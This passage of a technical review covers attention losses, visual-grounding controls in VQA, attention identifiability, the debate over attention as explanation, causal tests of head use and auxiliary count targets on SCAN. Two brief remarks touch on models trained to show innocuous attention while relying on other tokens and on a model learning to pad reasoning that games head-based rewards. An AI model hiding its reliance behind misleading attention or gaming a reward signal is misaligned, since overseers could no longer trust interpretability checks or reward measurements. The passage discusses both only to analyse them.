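Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained both methods with wrong targets. In one version they inverted the human scores, so that the least relevant regions became the most important. In two others they assigned random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn every epoch. The table gives average accuracy on the VQA-CP test over five runs. Its last two columns give the self-critical results for yes/no questions and for "other" questions, which are neither yes/no nor number questions.

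| Target regions | HINT | Self-critical | Self-critical, yes/no | Self-critical, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 40.1 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| Marked by people | 48.2 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| Random, new every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 45.1 |

Wrong regions gave the same overall gain as the right ones, and the small differences between versions were not statistically significant.

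Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, which is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. "No" is more common than "yes" in the VQA-CP training set, and less common in the test set. An extra loss that disturbs the model's fit weakens its tendency to answer "no", which raises the test score regardless of what the loss is designed to encourage. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. On ordinary VQA v2, where the tendency is useful, both methods lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% when they used human-marked regions.

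To test this explanation, they replaced the region loss with one that penalises the model for giving any answer a high score, even the correct one. This loss uses no information about the image. With it applied to just 1% of the training examples, the model scored 48.9%.

Human-marked regions may have helped on "other" questions, where the self-critical method scored 48.0% with them and 45.1% with random regions. Random regions gave higher scores on yes/no questions, so the overall averages were equal. Shrestha and colleagues tested only overall accuracy for significance, so the difference on "other" questions may be noise, although guessing "yes" can't raise scores in that category. HINT also moved the model's importance scores somewhat closer to the human maps, but in 70% of the model's correct answers, the most influential object was not among the three that people considered most relevant.

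Later work disputes how far the negative result extends. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combines four objectives, including one that keeps answers stable when unimportant regions change, and reports better accuracy both on ordinary test data and under distribution shift. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) argues that the usual experiments were unfair to these methods. The vector for a marked region often lacks the information needed to answer, so pointing a model to the right region can't help much. With corrected inputs, the methods worked much better.

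The result doesn't transfer directly to attention losses, because HINT and self-critical reasoning change how the answer responds to a region, while an attention loss changes how much of the region's content the model receives. Regularisation may explain why HINT helped and the attention loss on Up-Down didn't. The preference for common answers probably lies largely in the layers that choose the answer, which HINT changes directly and the attention loss doesn't reach. Attention losses still need the control, because any extra loss can change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to its targets.

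### Scrambled targets for attention losses

A scrambled-target control trains a network with the same attention loss, loss weight, heads, schedule and target sharpness, but puts the targets at the wrong positions. If accuracy on new combinations is 60% without the loss, 66% with correct targets and 65% with scrambled ones, correct positions account for about one point of the gain, and the rest comes from having the loss at all.

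This control is missing from the experiments by Hupkes and colleagues on lookup tables, by Oren and colleagues and Yin and colleagues on parsing, by Zhang and colleagues on LEGO, and by Chen and colleagues on syntactic attention. Its absence matters most for Oren and colleagues' parsers, which gained accuracy on withheld templates but lost it on ordinary test questions. HINT and self-critical reasoning showed a similar trade-off, so training the parsers on a wrong alignment might have produced part of the same gain. Regularisation is a less plausible explanation for the lookup table results, because weakening a harmful bias wouldn't by itself teach a network to apply tables in the right order.

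If scrambling moves every target in a lookup task one word to the right, the network could still learn the correct procedure, because the targets still run through the input in order and a recurrent encoder's state at each position still contains the previous word. Random positions avoid this problem but can harm the network, because a head that must attend to an irrelevant word may stop supplying something the network needs. A performance gap between networks trained on correct and scrambled targets could therefore come from this harm rather than from a benefit of the correct targets, so the comparison also needs a network trained without the attention loss.

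A recent comparison suggests that the choice of target matters for attention losses on images. In *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B with a squared-error loss on the final layer's attention from the answer to the image, comparing labels from four automatic sources. Only two of the four gave better results than training without an attention loss. The most effective labels marked regions where replacing the content with an image generator changed two other models' answers. If the loss had helped only as a regulariser, all four sources should have helped about equally. But the labels also differed in shape, and the researchers tuned the loss weight separately for each source, so this is weaker evidence than a scrambled control would give.

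### Localization-Head Alignment

*Look at Where You Think* (October 2026) applies an attention loss to a current model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Its main experiments use Qwen3.5-4B and questions about small details in high-resolution images. A 4K image becomes about 8,100 visual tokens, and a kite in the sky may take up only a handful of them. The method, Localization-Head Alignment, trains a few heads to attend to the relevant tokens.

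To choose the heads, the researchers used 96 questions, each with a box marking the relevant object in the image. They scored each of the model's 128 full-attention heads by how much more of its attention to the image fell inside that box than inside other boxes of the same area. They did not consider whether the answers were correct. When the heads were ranked separately on one of the test benchmarks, six of the top eight were the same.

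They then tested whether the model depended on these heads. Disabling the top four reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 60.3%, while disabling four random heads in the same layers reduced it only to 73.5%. Part of the larger drop may come from unfinished answers, since 327 of 1,396 responses ran out of tokens with the top four disabled, compared with 24 with the random four disabled. A second test avoided this problem by making the model choose an answer without reasoning. Disabling eight high-scoring heads lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 36.8%, and disabling random heads had no effect.

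Heads that attend strongly to the image aren't necessarily useful. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) examined the 100 heads that attend most to image tokens in a vision-language model. Blocking their attention to the image caused no more image-specific damage than doing the same to control heads from the same layers.

The alignment loss applies where the reasoning states a visual fact. When the model writes "the kite is blue", the loss acts on the position that predicts "kite". Let G be the visual tokens inside the kite's box, B an equal number of background tokens, and p(G) and p(B) a head's total attention weight on each set. The loss for that head is:

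L = −log [p(G) / (p(G) + p(B))]

If a head puts 0.03 of its weight on the kite and 0.01 on the background, the ratio of kite weight to total image weight is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. Weights of 0.6 and 0.2 give the same loss. The loss therefore trains where in the image a head attends, not how much it attends to the image. Its gradient also depends on this ratio, so it stays strong for a head that gives the image little weight.

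The researchers apply the loss to the top ten heads in two stages:

1. During fine-tuning, the model trains on 65 of its own correct responses, with the alignment loss added to the usual loss on the text. Only 44 tokens in 15 of these responses carry the alignment loss, and its gradient reaches only the query matrices of the ten heads.
2. During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight responses to each question and receives a reward for correct answers. The alignment loss applies only to the correct responses, and its gradient can reach all the model's parameters.

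Each stage has a matched control that removes only the alignment loss. The fine-tuning control uses the same responses, order, number of updates and trainable parameters. Overall accuracy covers 1,396 questions from the benchmarks V\*, HR-Bench 4K and TreeBench. The last column covers only TreeBench's reasoning questions.

| Training | Alignment loss | Overall accuracy | TreeBench reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
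| None | None | 74.1 | 35.5 |
| Fine-tuning | None | 74.7 | 39.1 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 76.1 | 41.4 |
| Fine-tuning, 100 steps of reinforcement learning | None | 74.4 | 35.9 |
| Fine-tuning, 100 steps of reinforcement learning | In fine-tuning only | 76.1 | 39.3 |
| Fine-tuning, 50 steps of reinforcement learning | In fine-tuning only | 75.7 | – |
| Fine-tuning, 50 steps of reinforcement learning | In both stages | 76.6 | 41.2 |

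The full method reached 76.6%, 2.5 points above the original model. Its largest gain was 5.7 points on TreeBench's reasoning questions, or about 15 questions. Fine-tuning without the alignment loss gained 3.6 points on the same questions, but this gain almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. On TreeBench's perception questions, the full method scored 2.0 points below the original model.

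The best evidence for the loss comes from the two models with 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which differ only in whether the fine-tuning included the alignment loss. The aligned model scored 1.8 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.9) and wrote 20% fewer tokens. It also did better on questions where both models finished, so the gain doesn't come only from responses that would otherwise have run out of tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model that answers directly, was trained with a version of the method and scored 2.5 points higher than its matched control (interval 0.3 to 4.7).

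The evidence for the attention term in reinforcement learning is weaker. The term added 0.9 points of accuracy, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.2, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. It had a clearer effect on the attention pattern. On a fixed set of responses, the ratio in the loss rose from 0.76 to 0.86 with the term and stayed at 0.76 without it.

An earlier method gave different results in two papers. *Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also added an attention loss to reinforcement learning, but applied it to the average of all the heads in one layer. It reports average gains of 2.5 to 3.1 points across three models, compared with the same reinforcement learning without the loss. In *Look at Where You Think*, this method scored 73.6% on Qwen3.5-4B, the same as reinforcement learning without it. The two papers used different models and mostly different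 benchmarks, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it suggests that gains of this size depend on the set-up.

### What the matched controls leave open

The controls for Localization-Head Alignment separate the effect of the loss from the effect of extra training, but they don't show whether the targets need to be correct, because every model trained with the loss used correct boxes. Shrestha and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit this case well, since these benchmarks weren't built to reverse the answer frequencies of the training data. The gains over the 100-step control were also largest, between 3.4 and 4.0 points, on questions about several objects or their positions, where better attention to the right regions should help. But an extra loss could have other general effects, such as making the model's reasoning shorter.

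A test with scrambled boxes would take little compute, since fine-tuning takes less than one hour on a single graphics processor. The researchers could assign each of the 44 tokens a box of the same size elsewhere in the image. If the model still gained about 1.4 points over fine-tuning without the loss, the correct boxes could not be the reason for the gain.

The benchmarks don't test new combinations of known parts either, because nobody withheld particular combinations from training. The training questions come from other data sets, and the researchers removed those whose images matched a test image, so the results show some transfer to new images and question formats. A compositional version could leave every blue kite out of the training data while keeping other blue objects and kites of other colours. With a pretrained model such as Qwen3.5-4B, the combination would be new only in fine-tuning,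 because the pretraining data almost certainly included blue kites.

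## Why a correct attention pattern can go unused

An attention loss doesn't train what a head extracts from the positions it attends to, so the head can match its target pattern exactly while the answer comes from other parts of the model.

### Different weights with the same output

Suppose a head attends to three positions whose value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, its output is:

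0.2 · (1, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 1) + 0.3 · (1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5)

Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 also give (0.5, 0.5). If these weights were the target pattern, an attention loss could move the head fully to its target without changing what later layers receive.

Different attention patterns can give the same output even when no two values are identical. If four positions have the values (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), splitting the weight evenly between the first and last gives (0.5, 0.5), and so does splitting it evenly between the middle two, although the two patterns have no position in common.

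Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that when a sequence is long enough, a head's attention pattern can always change without changing its output. Keeping the output the same sets at most d conditions on the n attention weights, where n is the number of positions and d is the length of a value vector. The weights must also add up to 1, so they can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions. They must not fall below zero either, but softmax weights all start above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is possible. In the standard BERT model d is 64, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 such directions.

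Brunner and colleagues also calculated what they call effective attention, the weights that remain after removing the part that has no effect on the output. Effective attention resembled the original weights less as the text got longer. In BERT's middle layers, heads put a lot of weight on the token that separates two passages, but this peak disappeared in effective attention. Effective attention can include negative weights, so the weights can no longer be read as shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction to address this problem.

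The proof assumes that attention weights can be chosen freely, but a real head computes them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts an alternative pattern only if the head could compute it.

Sharp patterns also leave less room for a different pattern to produce the same output. If a head puts all its weight on one position, any other pattern must move some of that weight to other positions. The output then stays the same only if the value at the original position is a weighted average of the other values. Different patterns with equal outputs are therefore less of a concern for lookup tasks, where each target is a single word, than for parsers that spread their attention over a phrase.

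### Small values, mixed positions and other routes

A position's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight times a vector, which the head computes with its value and output matrices. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 therefore contributes less (0.09) than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 (0.2). *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured both factors in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. For the separator token, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so the separator contributed little despite the attention it received. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06.

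The usual explanation is that a head with nothing useful to collect puts its attention weight on the separator, where it does no harm. An attention loss could create the same situation by making a head attend to a position that the task doesn't need. Training can then satisfy both the task loss and the attention loss by shrinking the head's values at that position, and the attention loss gives the value matrix no gradient that would prevent this.

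The vector at a position also contains information from words at other positions. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token influences each vector in BERT. The token at the vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% of the influence after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest influence on 30% of the vectors. A linear map could still identify the original word 93% of the time in the last layer. An attention weight therefore usually does correspond to the word at that position, but the head may be collecting other information from the vector there.

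The question about Gdańsk shows how this can mislead. Suppose the prompt is:

"Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Tokyo is the capital of Japan. Gdańsk is in Poland. Osaka is in Japan. What is the capital of the country that Gdańsk lies in?"

In one possible case, an attention loss has trained a head to attend from "Gdańsk" in the question to "Poland" in the third sentence. An earlier head that connects repeated words may already have copied "Warsaw" from the first sentence to this second mention of "Poland". The trained head would then retrieve the answer, "Warsaw", even though its attention map shows only the first step of the intended procedure.

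Information can also bypass the head. Other heads may carry it, as in the network that Tang and colleagues traced. A transformer also adds each layer's input to its output. This addition, called the residual path, carries earlier information forward whether or not any head attends to it.

*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where the network uses the attention pattern but not the content it selects. A review classifier could learn to attend to a comma when a review is positive and to a full stop when it is negative. Later layers could then classify the review by which mark was attended to. Changing the pattern would change the answer, even though neither mark is related to the reviewer's opinion.

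### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. They mostly studied recurrent text classifiers, which use a single attention layer to form a weighted sum of their internal states and then predict a label.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output when they deleted the word. If attention explained the decision, the measures should rank the words similarly. The average rank correlation between attention and the gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across data sets for recurrent models, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for models that processed each word separately before attention. In a recurrent model, the state at each word also reflects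 its neighbours, and the difference suggests that this mixing causes much of the mismatch.

Shuffling the attention weights at random, with the rest of the model unchanged, often hardly affected the output. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. A targeted search found weights for the same review that favoured "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Such alternatives existed for many texts. The main exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words clearly indicate the condition and moving attention away from them changed the positive diagnoses.

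In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items from attention by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the others to add up to 1. Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one. But on four data sets, neither removal changed the chosen label in 84–90% of cases, even though these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. One likely reason is that several sentences in a document often point to the same label, so the model can use one without depending on it.

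Serrano and Smith removed items in ranked order until the label changed. Ranking by attention often took fewer removals than a random order. In ten of the 16 models whose encoders mix information between words, ranking by gradients took fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the test cases. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, a reply mainly to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argued that finding another set of weights with the same output doesn't make the original explanation wrong, because a decision can have more than one adequate explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A binary classifier reduces an average film review of 179 tokens to one number, so many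 sets of weights unsurprisingly give the same result.

In their own experiments, they first tested whether the models needed attention at all, by fixing a recurrent model's attention weights to be equal for every word and retraining it. On two news data sets, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, so the learned weights contributed little to performance on those data sets. Jain and Wallace had also found their lowest correlations on one of the two, which covers hockey and baseball.

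Next, they took the attention weights from a trained recurrent model and imposed them on a simpler model that processes each word without its context. They repeated this with attention weights from an adversary, a second recurrent model trained to match the first model's predictions while using different attention weights. The table gives F1 scores for two medical and two film-review data sets.

| Model | Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST reviews | IMDb reviews |
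|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Learned with the task | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent | Equal for every word | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple | Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple | Learned with the task | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple | Recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple | Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

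The simple model did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent model's weights contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of reviews. On the anaemia data, they worked as well as the recurrent model's weights, so a second, equally useful pattern exists there.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversary test did not produce different attention in question answering or in judging whether one sentence follows from another. But *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the adversary has to copy the first model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. This pushes it towards the same attention, so failing to find an alternative is weak evidence that none exists.

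Jain and Wallace are right that an attention map alone doesn't show what an answer depended on. But their broader claim that attention offers no meaningful explanation is too strong, given how useful the learned weights were to another model. Both sides of the dispute accept that the weights matter in some tasks and barely matter in others, so each case needs its own test.

Such a test is even more important for networks trained with an attention loss. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence relies partly on the task loss having trained the attention and the layers above it together, so that the model learned to attend where doing so helped with the task. An attention loss rewards a head for attending to particular positions whether or not this helps the model produce the answer. Brunner and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained models to show innocuous attention patterns while relying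 on other tokens.

### Four tests of use

Image models improved just as much when the attention loss favoured irrelevant regions, so better accuracy after training with such a loss doesn't show that the network uses the attention pattern. The four tests below, starting with the weakest, examine a trained network directly to check whether its answer "Warsaw" depends on the head that attends from "Gdańsk" to "Poland".

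**Correlation with accuracy.** The researcher compares how much weight the head puts on the right country when the network answers correctly and when it answers incorrectly. The network passes if the weight is higher for correct answers. As with the calendar requests, this is weak evidence, because the network could both attend and answer more accurately when the city is familiar.

A failure is also weak evidence, because the head may find Poland every time and all the errors may occur in the second step. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in language models told not to use a particular word. In difficult cases, the share of attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide differences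 in a few heads.

To disable the head, the researcher replaces its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. If accuracy falls much further than it does after disabling other heads in the same layer, the network depends on something in this head's output. That might not be the country, since the head could also be marking where the question begins. Zeros can also lower accuracy by themselves, because later layers may never have received such an input. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining attention weights to avoid a similar problem.

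If accuracy doesn't fall when a head is disabled, the network can work without it but may still use it when it is there. Disabling the suspected backup heads at the same time helps to distinguish a redundant head from an unused one.

To replace the pattern, the researcher moves the head's weight from "Poland" to "Japan" in the fourth sentence. A network that uses the pattern should now answer "Tokyo". This test is stronger than disabling the head, because general damage could make the network stop answering "Warsaw" but would rarely make it answer "Tokyo". Shuffling the weights, as Jain and Wallace did, gives no specific answer to check for.

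If the network still answers "Warsaw", the information may be taking another route, or the head's values may be too small to affect the answer. The researcher should first check that the head's output changed, since two patterns can produce the same output. The researcher can also insert the correct pattern when the head has attended to the wrong country, as in an experiment with oracle attention, where the correct weights are put into an already trained network. If the answer becomes correct, later layers can use the pattern.

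The researcher keeps all the attention weights fixed and replaces only the value the head receives from "Poland" with one from a second prompt, in which Gdańsk is in Japan. If the model now answers "Tokyo", the answer depends on the content the head collects and not only on where the head attends. Editing the word in the original prompt would be a much weaker test, because every head would receive the change.

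The test is more precise if the second prompt is changed to give Kyoto as the capital of Japan, while the original gives Tokyo. If the head passes on the country, a later part of the network will look up Japan's capital in the original prompt and answer "Tokyo". If an earlier layer had already attached the capital to the country's name, the head will pass on "Kyoto" instead. Only the answer "Tokyo" shows that the network carries out the two steps in the intended order.

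If the answer stays "Warsaw", the network may have memorised it or may be getting the country from elsewhere, such as another head. To find out which, the researcher can change the values that several heads receive, or the values at several positions. A pass applies only to the kind of prompt tested, so a test of compositional generalisation should include cities that were never paired with their capitals in training. Researchers can also build these swaps into training, which is called interchange intervention training.

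### A subnetwork that uses syntax and something else

A network can pass a test of whether it uses the correct attention pattern and still have another way to reach the answer. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, found evidence of this in small transformers trained without an attention loss.

The networks learned either to translate English into Japanese or to turn English sentences into logical forms. In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". In one test, such phrases modified indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". Accuracy on this test was 47.0% for translation and 55.3% for logical forms, although both networks were almost perfect on ordinary test data.

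Kumon and Yanaka then searched each trained network for a subnetwork that did better, using a trained mask that removes some of the weights and leaves the others unchanged. The resulting subnetworks kept roughly half to two thirds of the weights in most layers and scored 91.4% and 91.2%. However, they trained the mask on other examples of the same new combination, so these scores show what the trained weights can do after such examples have been used to select among them. The full networks did not generalise this well by themselves.

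The researchers erased information about grammar from every layer to find out what the subnetworks relied on. Their method changes the internal vectors just enough that no linear classifier can recover it. Translating individual words, which needs no grammar, remained nearly as accurate as before.

Erasing all information about phrase boundaries reduced the subnetworks' accuracy almost to zero, so they did use syntax. Kumon and Yanaka then erased only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects, which should have made a network that relied entirely on the compositional rule fail on every test sentence. Accuracy fell much less than after the full erasure, so the subnetworks must have handled many of the sentences in some other way, which Kumon and Yanaka call a non-compositional solution. They infer this solution from the accuracy that remained and don't identify its steps.

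With the partial erasure, the translation score hardly changed after the first 200 of 500 passes through the training data, while the intact subnetwork kept improving. This suggests that the non-compositional solution develops first and the use of syntax grows more slowly alongside it. An attention loss might make the use of syntax develop faster, but it would not necessarily remove the non-compositional solution.

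When Kumon and Yanaka added training sentences in which relative clauses modify direct and indirect objects, the full networks' accuracy on the original test rose by about 40%. Most of that gain disappeared when they erased the information about modified indirect objects, so the extra examples seem to have taught the networks to use the right features.

They chose erasure partly because swapping internal values is hard to define for sentences like these. In the Gdańsk question, one country can replace another, but there is no obvious substitute for the fact that "in the room" modifies "the girl". The strongest test in the previous section therefore isn't always available.

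### Head scores as a training signal

*ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to decide which parts of a language model's reasoning to reward. It aims to shorten that reasoning, because models often keep checking an answer they have already found. The method assumes that certain heads attend to the necessary steps when the model writes its final solution.

A reasoning step's score is the total attention its tokens receive from the final solution, divided by the number of tokens in the step. To find useful heads, the researchers took correct responses to 300 fairly easy mathematics questions, had three language models label each step as necessary or redundant, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. They counted how often each head gave a necessary step a higher score than a redundant one from the same response. The best head did so 95% of the time in a model with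 1.5 billion parameters and 96% of the time in one with 7 billion, while most heads were at or below the 50% expected by chance.

Training uses the average score from the top three heads. The model writes several responses to each question, and the reward favours short, correct answers. If a correct response does better than the others, its low-scoring steps get less credit. If a correct response does worse, usually because it is too long, its high-scoring steps are not penalised.

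The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The length reward alone uses the same reward without the head scores.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 8,005 | 70.2% | 6,561 |
| Length reward alone | 62.2% | 4,046 | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| Length reward and head scores | 61.8% | 3,114 | 73.1% | 2,922 |

The length reward accounts for the whole gain in accuracy. The head scores shortened the responses by a further 23% and 31% with almost no loss of accuracy, which suggests that they help to separate useful steps from padding. Repeating the training with heads that rank steps no better than chance would show how much of this effect depends on choosing the right heads.

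Nie and colleagues also checked whether the heads kept their roles during training. They repeated the ranking test after 500 and 1,000 training steps and compared each head's result with its result in the original model. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.88 for the smaller model and 0.93 and 0.89 for the larger one. However, they describe this check for training on the length reward. That reward doesn't involve the head scores, so the check shows that the heads are stable in the easier case.

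A high correlation also does not rule out some decline, because it would still be 1 if every head became worse at ranking steps by the same amount. Since it covers all the heads, it could also stay high even if the three heads used in training changed.

Once the scores affect training, redundant text that happens to attract attention from the three heads gets more credit than other redundant text. The model could gradually learn to write more of it, which would make the scores less accurate. The results give some indirect evidence against a severe decline in the scores' accuracy, since responses became much shorter without becoming less accurate, and phrases such as "Wait" became rarer. Repeating the ranking test on models trained with the head scores, using newly labelled steps, would measure any decline directly.

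Another experiment tested whether the model needs the high-scoring steps. On competition problems, the researchers scored each step with the single best head, deleted either the top or the bottom 30% of steps, and had the model write its solution from the rest. The model solved fewer problems without the high-scoring steps, while deleting the low-scoring ones had little effect, so the scores do identify steps the model needs. But deletion hides a step from every head, so the model may be using those steps through heads other than the one that scored them.

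AttnPO also puts less pressure on its heads than an attention loss does. It uses head scores to decide how much credit each step gets, whereas an attention loss changes the weights specifically to improve the score. Even if the heads stayed reliable throughout AttnPO's training, a head score used directly as a loss could stop reflecting what the head does.

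## Extra losses on outputs and on interventions

An attention loss is one way to train a network to work in intended steps, but other losses can do this without specifying its attention weights. One kind depends on the network's output, for instance by training it to output its progress through the task. Another depends on the network's output after a researcher has replaced one of its internal values. Both kinds have produced large gains on compositional splits.

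### Counting down through a SCAN command

Jiang and Bansal's transformer failed on "jump around left twice" because it treated familiar phrases as whole units. To separate the repetition from the repeated action, they trained it to output two sequences of numbers alongside the actions. One counts the repetitions still to come, and the other counts the actions still to come within the current repetition. For "jump left thrice", the training targets are:

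| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | LTURN | JUMP | LTURN | JUMP | LTURN | JUMP |
| Repetitions to come | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions to come in this repetition | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A program derives both counts from SCAN's grammar, so nobody has to annotate the commands. When "and" or "after" joins two commands, the program adds 3 to the first count and 8 to the second throughout the command that follows the joining word. Neither command can have more than three repetitions or more than eight actions per repetition, so the two never share a number.

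At each step, the decoder receives the previous action and both previous counts. These counts are correct during training, but during testing they are the model's own predictions. The decoder can use them to find its place in the command instead of working it out from the actions so far. For example, at the fourth step of "jump left thrice" the counts are 1 and 0, meaning that this repetition is finished and one more follows.

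The table gives test accuracy for the same transformer with and without the counts. SCAN's three MCD splits follow the same principle as CFQ's.

| Split | No counts | Both counts, best of five runs | Both counts, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jump" | 95.82 | 98.52 | 98.32 |
| Length | 0.00 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MCD1 | 7.66 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| MCD2 | 3.25 | 100.0 | 90.1 |
| MCD3 | 6.12 | 100.0 | 98.2 |

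The transformer has only two layers in each half and two heads per layer. For comparison, a pretrained T5 model with 11 billion parameters had scored between 2.4% and 16.8% on the MCD splits. A purpose-built system had already reached 100% on all five splits, but it used separate models for recognising a function such as "twice" and for applying it.

The headline figure of 100% is less reliable on MCD2, where individual runs ranged from 80.1% to 100%. The MCD2 training set has no commands of the form "X after Y twice". The counts track progress within each of the two joined commands but don't help to combine them, which probably explains the wider spread.

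### What each count contributes

Neither count is enough without the other. These are accuracies on the development data:

| Counts | MCD1 | MCD2 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.52 | 3.54 | 0.00 |
| Repetitions to come | 15.98 | 5.07 | 0.77 |
| Actions to come in this repetition | 43.21 | 14.15 | 24.59 |
| Both | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

In "jump around left twice", the count within a repetition runs from 7 to 0 twice. It is 0 at the end of both repetitions, so the model still has to work out whether to stop. The count of repetitions is 1 for the first eight steps and 0 for the next eight, but it doesn't indicate when each repetition ends. Together, the two counts determine the model's place.

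With both counts, very little training data is enough. Training on 5% of the MCD1 training set (418 commands) gave 97.8% on the development data, and the same share gave 89.6% on MCD2.

Surprisingly, adding commands without counts made the model less accurate. When Jiang and Bansal trained on all 8,365 commands of MCD1 but provided counts for only 418, accuracy was 72.7%. On MCD2, it was 29.5%. They think the extra commands encouraged the model to memorise whole phrases. Another possible explanation is that the decoder learned to rely less on the counts, because in 95% of the training examples it received a constant start symbol in their place.

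Jiang and Bansal conclude that the actions depend on the counts, because the accuracies of the two rise and fall together as the design changes. Both were 100% in one version and 51.43% in another. But the match could also have a common cause, since a model that misreads "twice" would get both wrong. An intervention to test this would be easy because the counts are inputs to the decoder. If the repetition count were changed from 1 to 0 after the fourth step of "jump left thrice", a model that uses the count should stop there.

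A separate attention layer predicts the counts, and accuracy also depends on where in the decoder that layer's queries come from. With one choice of keys and values, development accuracy on MCD3 was 99.7% or 100% with queries from the first decoder layer and 51.4% with queries from the last. The paper argues that vectors with less context consistently make better queries, but with another choice of keys and values, queries taken halfway through the first layer gave 52.9%, against 57.1% from the last layer.

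Writing out intermediate results doesn't always have this effect. In the lookup-table experiments, the baselines also output each intermediate string and received it back, yet they did poorly on held-out data. Those strings gave the decoder the value it had reached, but not its position in the input. The counts in SCAN did give its position, as did the attention targets in the lookup tasks. This may explain the different outcomes, although the networks also differed in architecture.

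Like an attention loss, this method requires someone who already knows the procedure. SCAN's grammar makes the counts easy to generate, but natural language has no complete grammar. Gains were smaller on gSCAN, a version of the task set in a grid world. For a recurrent network, the counts raised accuracy on new adverb-verb pairs from 14.0% to 28.0%. When the network had seen only ten examples of "cautiously", accuracy rose from 2.0% to 4.9%. As with attention losses, a control with equally regular but wrong counts would show how much of the gain depends on the counts being correct.

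### Leaving intermediate positions free

Removing part of the loss can also lead a network to work in stages, according to an informal experiment described on an online forum. The task was to combine six symmetries of a triangle, such as rotations and reflections, in a given order. Because the order matters, a network can't use a shortcut like counting the minus signs in LEGO. It can either learn a 36-entry table for a single step and apply it repeatedly, or memorise 46,656 complete sequences.

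Language models normally learn to predict every next token. In this task, that means predicting randomly chosen symmetries at the positions where a stepwise network would need to store its intermediate results. Eight-layer transformers trained this way memorised the sequences. The experimenter then applied the loss only to the final answer until accuracy reached 100%, and switched to the usual loss afterwards. Both versions used the same weighting, which counted longer sequences more.

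In the network trained with the changed loss, successive intermediate results appeared at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5, roughly one step per layer with some steps sharing a layer. In the network trained on every token, they were never detectable above chance before the final position. Setting the vectors to zero at the layer where each intermediate result was needed greatly reduced the accuracy of the network with the changed loss, but not that of the other. Setting them to zero only in later layers affected neither network's accuracy.

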